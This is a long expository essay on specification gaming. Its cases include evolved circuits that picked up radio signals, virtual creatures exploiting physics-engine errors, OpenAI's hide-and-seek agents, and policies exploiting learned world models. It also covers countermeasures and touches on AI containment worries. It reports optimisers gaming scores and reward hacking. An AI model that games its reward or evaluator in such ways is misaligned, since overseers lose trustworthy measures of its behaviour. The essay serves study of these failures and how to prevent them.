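| Oscillator on target | 0.10 V | 25,000 Hz | 24,900 to 25,100 Hz | 3.08 |
| Receiver, during a steady spell | 0.03 V | 24,000 Hz | 23,000 to 25,000 Hz | 2.68 |
| Oscillator at the wrong frequency | 0.10 V | 15,000 Hz | 14,900 to 15,100 Hz | 1.88 |
| Same receiver, during an erratic spell | 0.03 V | 20,000 Hz | 5,000 to 40,000 Hz | 0.33 |
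| Faint noise | 0.005 V | none registered | none registered | 0.005 |

During the receiver's steady period, the fraction is 23,000/25,000, or 0.92, and the bracketed term is 24,000. Multiplying the two together and then by k gives 2.65, and the amplitude adds 0.03. The total, 2.68, is 87 per cent of a proper oscillator's score.

The receiver also scores well above the oscillator that runs steadily at 15 kHz. An engineer would much rather start from that oscillator, because it already generates its own signal and only needs tuning. But under rank selection, the receiver would have more offspring on average, so a population might move towards reception even if it already contained a real oscillator.

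Bird and Layzell blame the fact that the score rewarded amplifiers, even ones that only produced noise. In this example, amplitude accounts for 0.03 of the receiver's 2.68 points, and nearly all the rest comes from two milliseconds of fairly steady frequency. The reward for noise would explain why the search initially favoured amplifiers, since it is the only part of the score available to a circuit whose output is below the converter's 10-millivolt threshold. Above that threshold, the shortness of the frequency test matters more.

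### Oscillators that depended on their surroundings

The ten successful circuits oscillated at 25 kHz, but they depended on details that no designer would choose to rely on. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. The hand-built oscillator of Whitley and colleagues varied far less between chips.

Bird and Layzell could not fully explain how these oscillators worked. One candidate was beating, in which two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency combine to produce a slow one. Thompson had earlier evolved a simulated 4 kHz oscillator that worked this way, but when Bird and Layzell probed a typical circuit on the motherboard, they found no sign of beating. They also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected the real ones to have, but the simulated versions did not oscillate. They suspected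 that the switches played an important part. The motherboard was supposed to make every point of a circuit accessible, but a probe can reach only the two ends of a switch, not the circuitry inside.

Some of the oscillators worked until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They were apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances in their power supply, despite good laboratory supplies and extensive filtering, and unplugging the iron caused one. Unlike the receivers, which relied on signals from the PCs, these circuits did not need a signal from the iron. When the computer loaded one of them again, it worked whether the iron was on or off.

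However, the reloaded circuit failed to oscillate if the computer set the switches in a different order from the original. Bird and Layzell inferred that it needed some initial condition, such as a charge in a particular place, that only one switching sequence produced. The most likely explanation for both observations is that the circuit could settle into either oscillating or not oscillating. Loading it in the right order would start the oscillation, and a jolt from the power supply could end it. Unlike Thompson's tone circuit, an oscillator has no input signal to reset it.

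Bird and Layzell mention the oscilloscope in the same part of their paper, but the circuit Layzell described in 1998 was another NOT gate, evolved from a random population. A converter card in the computer scored the circuits, and the oscilloscope let people watch. The winning gate scored about 133,000 out of a possible 140,000, although it made no use of the 0-volt line and so should not have worked. Its current reached 0 volts through the oscilloscope's 10-megaohm input impedance. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working.

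In other ways this gate was more robust than the oscillators. When Layzell swapped its transistors for others, the scores were almost identical. The circuit also worked in simulation when a resistance replaced the oscilloscope, so an ordinary resistor would presumably have worked in the physical circuit. Layzell later evolved a NOT gate with all ten transistors available, and it did not need the oscilloscope.

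Other laboratories had similar experiences. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn, who led an evolvable systems group at NASA's Ames Research Center, described experiments in which someone had accidentally used a faulty wire, for instance to power the circuit. Replacing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

The signal that the receivers put out came from the PCs. The oscilloscope completed a circuit that did its job, and the soldering iron's only effect was a disturbance when someone unplugged it. Only the receivers scored highly for a task they weren't doing. The gate and the oscillators did what their scores measured under the test conditions, but might not do it under others. Bird and Layzell compare them to organisms in very stable habitats, which can survive as narrow specialists.

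### Did the receivers fail?

In the popular version of the story, the only problem with the circuit's output was where it came from. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, an essay on the risks of AI, describes the circuit as settling on a reliable sine wave more or less indistinguishable from the output of an engineer's oscillator. If that were true, one could argue that the circuit had done what the experimenters asked, and that they should have specified that it had to generate the signal itself.

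The circuits that Bird and Layzell describe produced a weak output whose frequency jumped about. Anyone who wanted a steady 25 kHz signal would have rejected them, even if they did not care where the signal came from. The circuits failed on any reasonable reading of the goal, which makes them a better example of Goodhart's law than the tone discriminator.

They were still the more interesting result for Bird and Layzell, whose paper is mainly about how organisms acquire new senses. The paper presents the radio as only the second device to construct its own sensor in a way comparable to natural evolution, after the electrochemical ear that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) uses the radio similarly in a discussion of interactive art. Layzell told Salon that he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor", as when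 a child solves a familiar problem in an original way. Nobody had set out to evolve a sensor, though, so the radio met a goal that the researchers adopted only after seeing the result.

### The radio in writing about AI

In the same article, Bird called the radio an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment, and writers on AI have mostly used it as one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) cites the radio as an early case of reward hacking, in which a solution satisfies the literal objective but not the designer's intent. The paper describes such solutions as "unexpected but formally correct", which fits the radio only if "correct" means high-scoring, since its output was not a regular oscillation. The paper also lists six ways reward hacking can arise, including Goodhart's law, but does not assign the radio to any of them.

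The philosopher Nick Bostrom alludes to the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The How We Get To Next essay expands on this passing reference. It argues that people may be unable to understand how an evolved machine works or what it draws on, and that attempts to contain a much more intelligent machine would fail because its makers would not anticipate every resource within its reach.

The experiment supports the worry about unanticipated resources well. It is weaker evidence for the worry about understanding, at least if the radios are the example, because Bird and Layzell worked out roughly what those circuits were doing. They could not explain the ten circuits that oscillated properly. The essay also describes the circuit as hijacking its neighbours' signals, but nothing in the experiment interfered with the PCs, which were already giving off radio waves.

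Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, include the radio in a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning. They say that the researchers removed the capacitors to force the search towards a non-obvious solution, and that the circuit's score was nearly perfect. The 2002 paper instead gives the cost of large capacitors as the practical background, and reports only "high fitness". Dharna and colleagues conclude that once an optimiser is exposed to the real world, anything that can influence its objective may become part of its effective environment, including wiring, ambient signals, laboratory conditions and humans. The motherboard experiments provide examples of the first three. People also affected these circuits, but only as electrical conductors, so evidence for any other kind of human influence has to come from other systems.

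## Virtual creatures that exploited errors in physics engines

The circuits that Thompson and Layzell evolved ran on real hardware, so whatever they did was physically possible. A creature that evolves in simulation can exploit errors in the physics code and score well with a movement that no real body could make. Karl Sims, who evolved swimming and walking creatures at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in the early 1990s, discovered several errors in his code this way. Other creatures of his scored well by falling over, which is physically possible, so fixing the code would not have stopped them.

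### What a physics engine computes

A physics engine is a program that calculates how simulated bodies move. It advances time in small steps, often a few thousandths of a second long. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) divides each step of MuJoCo, an engine popular in robotics research, into three calculations. The first turns the controller's command into torques at the joints, and the second turns the torques into accelerations. The third, called the integrator, uses the accelerations to calculate new velocities and positions. The engine must also detect which bodies are touching and add the forces between them.

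The integrator has to approximate, because real forces change continuously and the engine calculates them only once or a few times per step. Contacts are even harder to handle, because a falling block may be just above the floor at one step and partly inside it at the next, and the engine then has to push it out. As Zhou, Wu and colleagues explain in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), MuJoCo removes such an overlap gradually over several steps, while PhysX, another common engine, pushes the bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed. Neither engine guarantees that bodies won't overlap at the end of a step.

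Programmers also simplify the forces. In Sims's simulated water, each exposed surface met resistance proportional to its area and speed, but the water never moved. A shorter time step makes integration and contacts more accurate, but it does not improve a simplified force formula.

Short steps also take more computing time. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, which describes a later project of the same kind, repeats a comment by Sims that the physics was the hardest code to write and used more than 95 per cent of the processor time. An evolutionary search has to test thousands of creatures, so designers may be tempted to use the coarsest physics that looks right.

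### Sims's creatures

Each creature was a set of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genome was a graph that specified the blocks' sizes, how they fitted together, and a control network for each part. Each network read sensors for joint angle, contact and light, passed the readings through simple functions such as sums, comparisons and oscillators, and applied the results as torques at the joints. Body and controller evolved together, so Sims did not have to decide in advance how many limbs a creature would have or how it would use them.

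A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. For swimming, Sims turned off gravity, added water resistance, and scored speed by how far a creature's centre of mass moved from its starting point in about ten simulated seconds. Speed near the end of the test counted for more, so that one good push at the start would not win. On land, the score was horizontal speed. After 50 to 100 generations, successful swimmers included paddlers, tail-waggers and long, jointed watersnakes.

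Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, or even rounding errors. He called this a "lazy and often amusing" way to debug a physics program, though not necessarily a practical one. The web page for his video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) mentions a blooper reel in which the creatures found "unexpected methods of cheating".

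### The swimmers that twitched

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Sims co-wrote, explains one of these methods. His simulator at first used simple Euler integration, which worked well for ordinary movement but built up errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

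The explicit Euler method treats velocity and acceleration as constant throughout each step. Its effect is easiest to calculate for a weight on a frictionless spring, a crude stand-in for a limb that swings back and forth. If the weight swings f times a second, then ω = 2πf, and its acceleration at position x is −ω²x. With a step of length h, the method computes

new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·ω²·x

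The weight's energy, per unit of mass, is ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula produces two cross terms, +hω²xv and −hω²xv, which cancel. That leaves

new energy = old energy × (1 + (ωh)²)

A real weight on a frictionless spring would keep the same energy for ever. The simulated one gains some at every step, and the gain per step grows with the square of the frequency. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the results are:

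| Frequency | Gain per step | Energy after one second | Energy after one full swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 0.004% | 0.4% higher | 4% higher |
| 1 Hz | 0.39% | 48% higher | 48% higher |
| 3 Hz | 3.6% | 33 times as high | 3.2 times as high |
| 10 Hz | 39% | about 3 × 10^14 times as high | 28 times as high |

The error is negligible when a limb moves slowly, but it outweighs every other effect when the limb twitches fast. A fast limb fits more swings into a second, and the last column shows that each swing also gains more.

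Drag can hide the problem at low frequencies. Suppose drag alone would remove half the weight's energy every second. In the simulation, a 1 Hz swing still dies down, though more slowly than it should. A 3 Hz swing ends the second with about 17 times the energy it started with. Swings gain energy above about 1.3 Hz, so a programmer who tested only slower swings would see them fade roughly as expected. Sims's creatures had several joints and drove them actively, so the real case was more complicated, and the published account gives neither his step length nor the speeds the swimmers reached.

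Halving the time step cuts the one-second energy gain at 1 Hz from 48 to 22 per cent, but at 10 Hz the energy still grows by a factor of about 150 million. Changing the integrator works much better. Semi-implicit Euler, which MuJoCo offers as an option, updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, so the energy fluctuates within each swing but does not build up. The standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which calculates the forces four times per step, would lose about 8 per cent of the energy in a second at 10 Hz, so the weight would gain nothing from twitching.

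The simulator that Sims described in print in 1994 used a related method that also estimates the error and adjusts the time step accordingly. He presumably adopted it to fix the problem, since the Euler version came first.

### Collisions that supplied free energy

Sims found another error when he evolved creatures to jump. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. In reality, the forces between two parts of the same body are equal and opposite, so they cannot lift its centre of mass. After Sims patched the exploits, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. His published walkers include inchworms, hoppers and creatures that rock themselves along by wagging an appendage in the air.

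The 1994 simulator also guarded against overlapping parts. It shortened the time step whenever a new overlap exceeded a set tolerance, and it gave zero fitness to any creature whose parts overlapped at the start and could not be separated.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated each robot's stability from its number of cells and used a longer time step for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With the resulting long steps, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed them back up, and the robots used this push to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

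The length of the time step matters because a cell can sink further into the ground during a longer step. At a downward speed of 1 metre per second, it can sink 1 millimetre during a 1-millisecond step and 10 millimetres during a 10-millisecond step. If the engine pushes back like a spring, the energy of the push grows with the square of the depth, so by this rough calculation the longer step can supply up to 100 times as much energy.

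Under Cheney's rule, a creature's shape determined how accurately the simulator tested it. This was sensible for bodies that nobody was optimising, but an evolutionary search favoured the shapes with the least accurate tests. Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and changed how they calculated the time step. Other robots from the same system crawled like inchworms, using opposing groups of muscles, or supported thin limbs with a stiff, bone-like material.

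Another case in the same collection comes from the video game NERO, in which players train robots by evolution and can put up walls for them to walk around. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went back to walking around the walls.

William Punch worked with a group of physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms to score each arrangement. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. The search had exploited a formula that nobody had needed to check for atoms in such positions, rather than an error caused by the time step.

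### High scores within the laws of physics

Sims's first attempts to evolve walking produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. The score was average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds, and falling counted towards it. If a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples about its base, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, so it averages half a metre per second without any muscles. Doubling the height doubles the score. Some creatures added a somersault to travel further.

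Sims changed the test rather than the physics, which had no error. Before scoring each creature, he let it collapse by running the simulation with no friction and no muscle force until its centre of mass had stopped sinking. In a later contest, where two creatures competed for control of a cube, he also made each one start behind a sloping plane, so that taller creatures had to start further back and could not simply fall on the cube.

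Peter Krcah had similar trouble with jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, which were about 15 centimetres tall and got about 7 centimetres off the ground, but also tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold. The creatures that achieved them had a heavy head on top of a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

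Sims had measured jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, the pole trick scores nothing, because the head is near the ground by the time the foot is in the air. The tiny difference between the two formulas would be easy to miss until a creature exploited it.

Rerunning the winning creature with a better integrator or a much shorter time step can distinguish exploits of numerical error from exploits of the fitness measure. Sims's twitching swimmers should slow down and Cheney's robots should stop drifting, but a tower will still fall over in the same way. The test would miss the exploit involving Punch's carbon atoms, because the force model itself was wrong.

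The towers did not do what Sims wanted, because a tower can fall only once and he wanted creatures that kept going. He didn't object to their lack of legs, since he used "walking" loosely for any movement over land and accepted creatures that shuffled or hobbled. The twitching swimmers did keep going, and they would have been acceptable as cartoon characters. They failed because Sims, although he worked in computer graphics, wanted movement that was physically plausible as well as fast.

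### Hide-and-seek

Reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator in the same way. It trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error, making actions that led to a reward more likely in future. It usually doesn't breed a population of designs, but the score guides the search, as in evolution.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. The agents could push, grab and lock boxes and ramps, but received no reward for doing so. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area.

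The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box, and riding it to the shelter. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built anything.

Baker and colleagues trace this "box surfing" to a rule they had written themselves, though Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was on the ground, so if it held the box beneath it while moving, it took the box along. A real person standing on a box cannot do this, because they have only the box to push against. MuJoCo presumably calculated the effects of the force correctly, but the force should not have been available.

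Other tricks did exploit errors in the physics. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine, and Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed the examples. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Some hiders also took a box and ran away with it indefinitely, which required no physics error. The final version of the game prevented this with a 10-point penalty for leaving an 18-metre square.

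It is hard to say whether box surfing was a failure. It was a good way to win this particular game, and Baker and colleagues present it as one of six stages of strategy. It is also among the results that make their paper interesting. In their closing discussion, however, they list it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent.

### Robot simulators since 2025

Exploits have practical consequences in robotics, because engineers train a policy in simulation and then run it on a physical robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 review, warns that policies can perform very well in simulation just by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases, and may then endanger the robot and people near it. Detailed accounts of such cases seem to be rarer than warnings about them.

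One of the clearest examples comes from a robotic fish at ETH Zurich. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained its controller in MuJoCo with a simple water model that, like Sims's, doesn't track the water's motion. In this model, thrust depends on the square of the tail's speed, which is proportional to amplitude times frequency, so a swing of 30 degrees once a second produces the same thrust as a flutter of 3 degrees ten times a second. Real fish get their thrust from large strokes and the vortices these create, but the model leaves out the vortices.

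A policy that controlled the motor directly settled on the flutter. The researchers had fitted their water model to recordings in which 92 per cent of the power in the tail's movement was below 4 Hz. Only 44 per cent of the power in the unrestricted policy's tail movement was below 4 Hz, so most of its movement was outside the range where anyone had compared the model with real water. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the policy made the strokes smaller and faster. The researchers then had the policy choose the shape and rate of a regular tail beat, and capped the beat's frequency. This raised the share below 4 Hz to 97 per cent, and the real fish came within 20 centimetres of 13 out of 22 fixed targets in an outdoor pool.

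The fish looks like a modern version of Sims's twitching swimmers, but its flutter had a different cause. The error was in the formula for the force, so a perfect integrator would not have removed the flutter. It is also unclear how badly the flutter would have done in the pool, because Maloney and colleagues never tried it on the real fish. They say they only expect it to fail.

Reports about contact errors are more direct but give less detail. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), on training robots to assemble parts, found across several tasks that policies that exploited the simulator's contact dynamics worked less well on real robots than policies that grasped a part cleanly and inserted it directly. In the same paper, one policy kept dropping a nut onto a bolt and flipping it over, probably because of a badly specified reward. The researchers suspected that the reward accepted only one side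 of the nut as the top, although both sides were the same.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than its wording suggests. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) describes policies that pushed repeatedly to overcome faulty physics in simulated objects, and counts this as exploiting the simulator. But the faulty physics seems to have made the policies' task harder. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists vibrating joints and leaning postures as "physics exploits" in two standard walking tasks. Vibration may well be one, but walking with a lean doesn't violate any physical law.

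Researchers may also be missing exploits because they don't measure them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, notes that researchers check whether fingers pass through an object, if at all, only in the example motions the policy is supposed to copy, not in the motions the trained policy produces. A policy could then get a firm grip by pushing its fingers into the object, and its success rate would not reveal the exploit.

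An error in the contact code can also lower scores. Zhou and colleagues recorded a policy putting a can into a basket and letting go. The can then shot out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark counted the attempt as a failure. PhysX had falsely detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall. In 99 such events, the typical reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres, and the objects would have to separate at 5.4 metres per second to remove it in one 4-millisecond step. The error came from a fixed threshold in the collision detection that mishandled small pieces of thin wall. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before.

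Much the same kind of push moved Cheney's robots. It did not help the can-placing policy, although a few cans may have landed back in the basket and counted as successes. If the score had been the distance the can travelled, a search would probably have produced a policy that exploited the error.

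## Policies that exploit learned simulators

A world model is a neural network that learns the rules of a simulation from recordings, whereas programmers write the rules of a physics engine by hand. It predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a whole simulated episode. A policy can train on these episodes without using the real game or robot. It can then exploit the network's prediction errors, much like the bugs in Sims's code, but these errors can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line.

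### The monsters that stopped firing

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the classic case in *World Models* (2018). They used a scenario from a research version of the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

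Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. A second network, the predictive part of the world model, learned to forecast the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. The controller, a linear formula with 1,088 adjustable parameters, chose the moves. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES tuned those parameters, so the search worked much like the ones that produced Thompson's circuit and Sims's creatures. It scored each controller by how long the player survived inside the model.

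In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the modelled monsters from firing a single fireball in some games. Sometimes its movements made a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither tactic works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that such policies usually reach states unlike the training recordings, where the network's predictions are wrong. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

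The predictive network does not give a single answer for the next frame. It produces a mixture of several bell curves, which can represent separate possibilities such as a monster firing or holding fire, and the program draws the next frame from the mixture at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games (the figures after ± show the spread between games):

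| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost the maximum in the model. But they failed at the goal of surviving in the real game, where they did slightly worse than random play.

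The top row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. At a temperature of 0.1, the modelled monsters never fired, whatever the player did, because the samples never switched to the part of the mixture in which fireballs form. Almost any policy would have scored near the maximum without an exploit, so the search had only small differences in score to select on. The vanishing fireballs were a real exploit, but the table does not separate their effect on the score from the effect of monsters not firing in the first place.

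More randomness brought the fireballs back. It probably also made tricks less dependable, since a controller has to steer the model into a harmless state over a series of predictions, and each random draw can disrupt that. The model also became less realistic, with fireballs moving more erratically than in the real game and the player sometimes dying for no visible reason. At 1.30 the average real score was lower than at 1.15, although the controller played less riskily and its scores varied less. The best setting by real score was 1.15, but anyone going by the modelled scores would have chosen 0.10.

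### Simulation optimisation bias

A simulated score can be too high even if the simulator has no systematic error. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. An engineer rarely knows a robot's exact masses, friction and delays, so they treat these as random and draw n simulators with different values. Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over all the simulators that could be drawn, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n that were. Then

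bias = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

where each maximum is over all policies and E is the average over possible draws.

Let θ* be the policy with the highest J. In any sample, the top-scoring policy scores at least as high as θ*, so max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ*). Averaging both sides over all possible samples turns the right-hand side into J(θ*), because a sample average is unbiased for a policy chosen in advance. The left-hand side is biased because the same sample is used to choose the policy and to score it.

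Suppose a walking robot will meet either a slippery floor or a rough one, with equal probability, and can use one of three gaits (the scores are invented):

| Gait | Slippery floor | Rough floor | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short steps | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Long steps | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed steps | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With one simulator, the winning gait always scores 10, but the best possible average is 6, so the bias is 4. The winner really averages 5, so the engineer gets 5 points less than expected, one more than the bias. Muratore and colleagues call this extra point the optimality gap, the loss from picking a worse policy than the best one available.

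With two simulators, half the samples contain the same floor twice, and the winning score is 10. The other half contain one of each floor, and the mixed gait wins with 6. The average winning score is therefore 8, and the bias is 2. The bias falls to 1.25 with four simulators and about 0.48 with ten. Muratore and colleagues prove that adding simulators never increases the bias on average.

Policies trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved two tasks in simulation, balancing a ball on a plate and balancing a pole on a cart. On the physical devices, they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained on many varied simulators mostly worked on the physical devices.

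The bias closely resembles regressional Goodhart, with sampling error as the noise. It can arise without any policy behaving unusually, and a larger sample reduces it.

Sampling more simulators does not remove an error that they all share. Suppose every simulator uses the integrator that Sims's first swimmers exploited, and a fourth gait exploits it by twitching, scoring 12 points on both floors but 0 on a real floor. This gait wins in every sample, however large. The formula gives a bias of zero, because max J(θ) is also 12, being an average over simulators with the same faulty integrator. The definition assumes that reality is one of the simulators that might have been drawn.

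*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses the term more loosely, to mean the overestimate that results when a policy trains in one environment and runs in another. This definition would cover the twitching gait, but the reassuring result about adding more simulators would no longer apply.

### How far ahead a model can be trusted

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality, a definition that covers shared errors. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable when a policy can vary continuously. Unless the model gives every policy the same value, it either ranks all policies exactly as they rank in reality or gets at least one pair backwards. The proof compares the directions in which the two scores increase across the space of policies. Unless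 these directions agree everywhere, some small change to a policy raises its score in the model and lowers it in reality.

Such a reversal might be tiny, so the paper also asks when reversals larger than some tolerance ε are impossible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ (in total variation distance). Large reversals cannot happen if the effective number of steps a policy looks ahead is at most

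H = ½ × [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

With a tolerance of 1 point and an error of 1 per cent, H is 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.01 per cent raises H to 101 steps, so looking about ten times as far ahead requires a model with one hundredth of the error.

This worst-case result shows that a misranked pair exists, but training may never find it. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans over a short horizon and replans at every step, found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, the one task where it compared them. The paper attributes the small differences to the short horizon and perhaps the replanning.

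### A game policy that learned to avoid fights

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy entirely inside a world model of a multiplayer online battle arena, a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers and try to destroy each other's base. Each modelled episode lasted 1,400 time steps. Kieto then tested the policy in the real game against its built-in opponent program.

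After changes to the rewards and the episode length, the policy won 33.7 per cent of its games from one side of the map. No policy won from the other side, not even the supplied opponent when it played itself. Kieto then began retraining the world model continuously on the policy's newest real games. Real wins rose to about 30 in 60, fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates, and did the same after each reset.

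None of the quantities Kieto tracked inside the model gave a useful warning. During the collapse, the modelled reward correlated with real wins at only 0.23, and the strongest correlation for any internal measure was 0.37 in magnitude. Real kills and real deaths both correlated with real wins at over 0.8. The policy was learning to stop fighting because its reward penalised deaths and the model gave too much credit for gaining experience safely.

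Kieto stopped the collapse by removing the death penalty and adding an "anchor", a penalty for moving too far from the policy with the best record in real games. In a separate comparison, the anchor alone prevented the collapse, while removing the death penalty only delayed it by about ten updates. The final policy won 70.2 per cent of 600 fresh games from the favourable side.

Retraining the model did not prevent the collapse, but it was useful. The original model predicted about the right number of tower falls on its own training recordings, but 1.79 times the real number on the final policy's games. The retrained model predicted 1.16 times the real number on those games. Kieto also ran the same training inside frozen copies of both models, starting from a policy that won 53 per cent of its games. Policies trained in the original model won 49.0 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for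 those trained in the retrained model.

These are strong results for a single game, although the main runs used one random seed each. They also depended heavily on about 46,000 real games, which the project played mostly to choose between versions of the policy.

### Video models of robots

World models for robots often generate video. The policy is typically a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Another network classifies the generated video as a success or failure, so a policy can be rewarded for a grasp that works in the video but would fail on a real robot.

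In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a policy's success inside a learned video model could keep rising during training while its success in the test environment lagged behind. The test environment in this comparison was LIBERO, a benchmark that is itself a simulation. The two success curves agreed better after they retrained the video model on new recordings from the improved policy. They also started some generated episodes close to the critical moment of a task, so that errors had less time to build up.

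Across two groups of LIBERO tasks, the results were:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% |
| Video model trained on 1,500 recordings of the starting policy | 75.8% |
| The same, with 1,000 more recordings of the starting policy | 77.5% |
| The same, with 1,000 recordings of the improved policy instead | 82.5% |

Extra recordings helped much more when they came from the policy about to train in the model. But even training in the uncorrected model raised success by about 26 points, so a policy can benefit greatly from a model whose scores are too optimistic. On a physical Franka arm, the full method raised average success from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent.

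Some of the optimism is present before any policy trains in the model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful robot movements, ran them to see which now failed, and gave 484 verified failures to a released world model. It rated 79 per cent of them as likely successes. Further training on failures of this kind reduced the figure to 30 per cent in one model and an average of 38 per cent across four. The first of these models also went from rating 31 per cent of real successes as failures to rating 38 per cent that way, so part of the improvement came from a general shift towards predicting failure. On another set of tasks, a model rated only 2.5 per cent of failures as successes, but 99 per cent of successes as failures.

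*DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar bias when world models estimate how often existing policies succeed. The fitted line for its baseline was predicted rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087, so a policy that never succeeds would have a predicted success rate of almost 9 per cent. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Other models rank policies well. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates across a varied set of robot policies. This is good evidence for using the model to compare similar policies, but weaker evidence that its predictions hold for a policy trained for thousands of episodes to maximise its score inside the model.

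### Penalising unreliable predictions

Another countermeasure reduces the reward wherever the model seems unreliable. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an additional network to give each generated clip a score H estimating how far it departs from reality. The policy's reward becomes (1 − αH) × R, where R is the original reward and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, for example, an apparent success receives a reward of 0.85 instead of 1.

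The new method raised average success on LIBERO from 48.7 per cent for the starting policy to 63.7 per cent, while a version of WoVR without its retraining step reached 60.9 per cent. On a physical robot, the new method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the WoVR version in 29, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the new method is better. Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group of tasks, and they acknowledge that the quality measures H is based on are only a proxy for physical validity.

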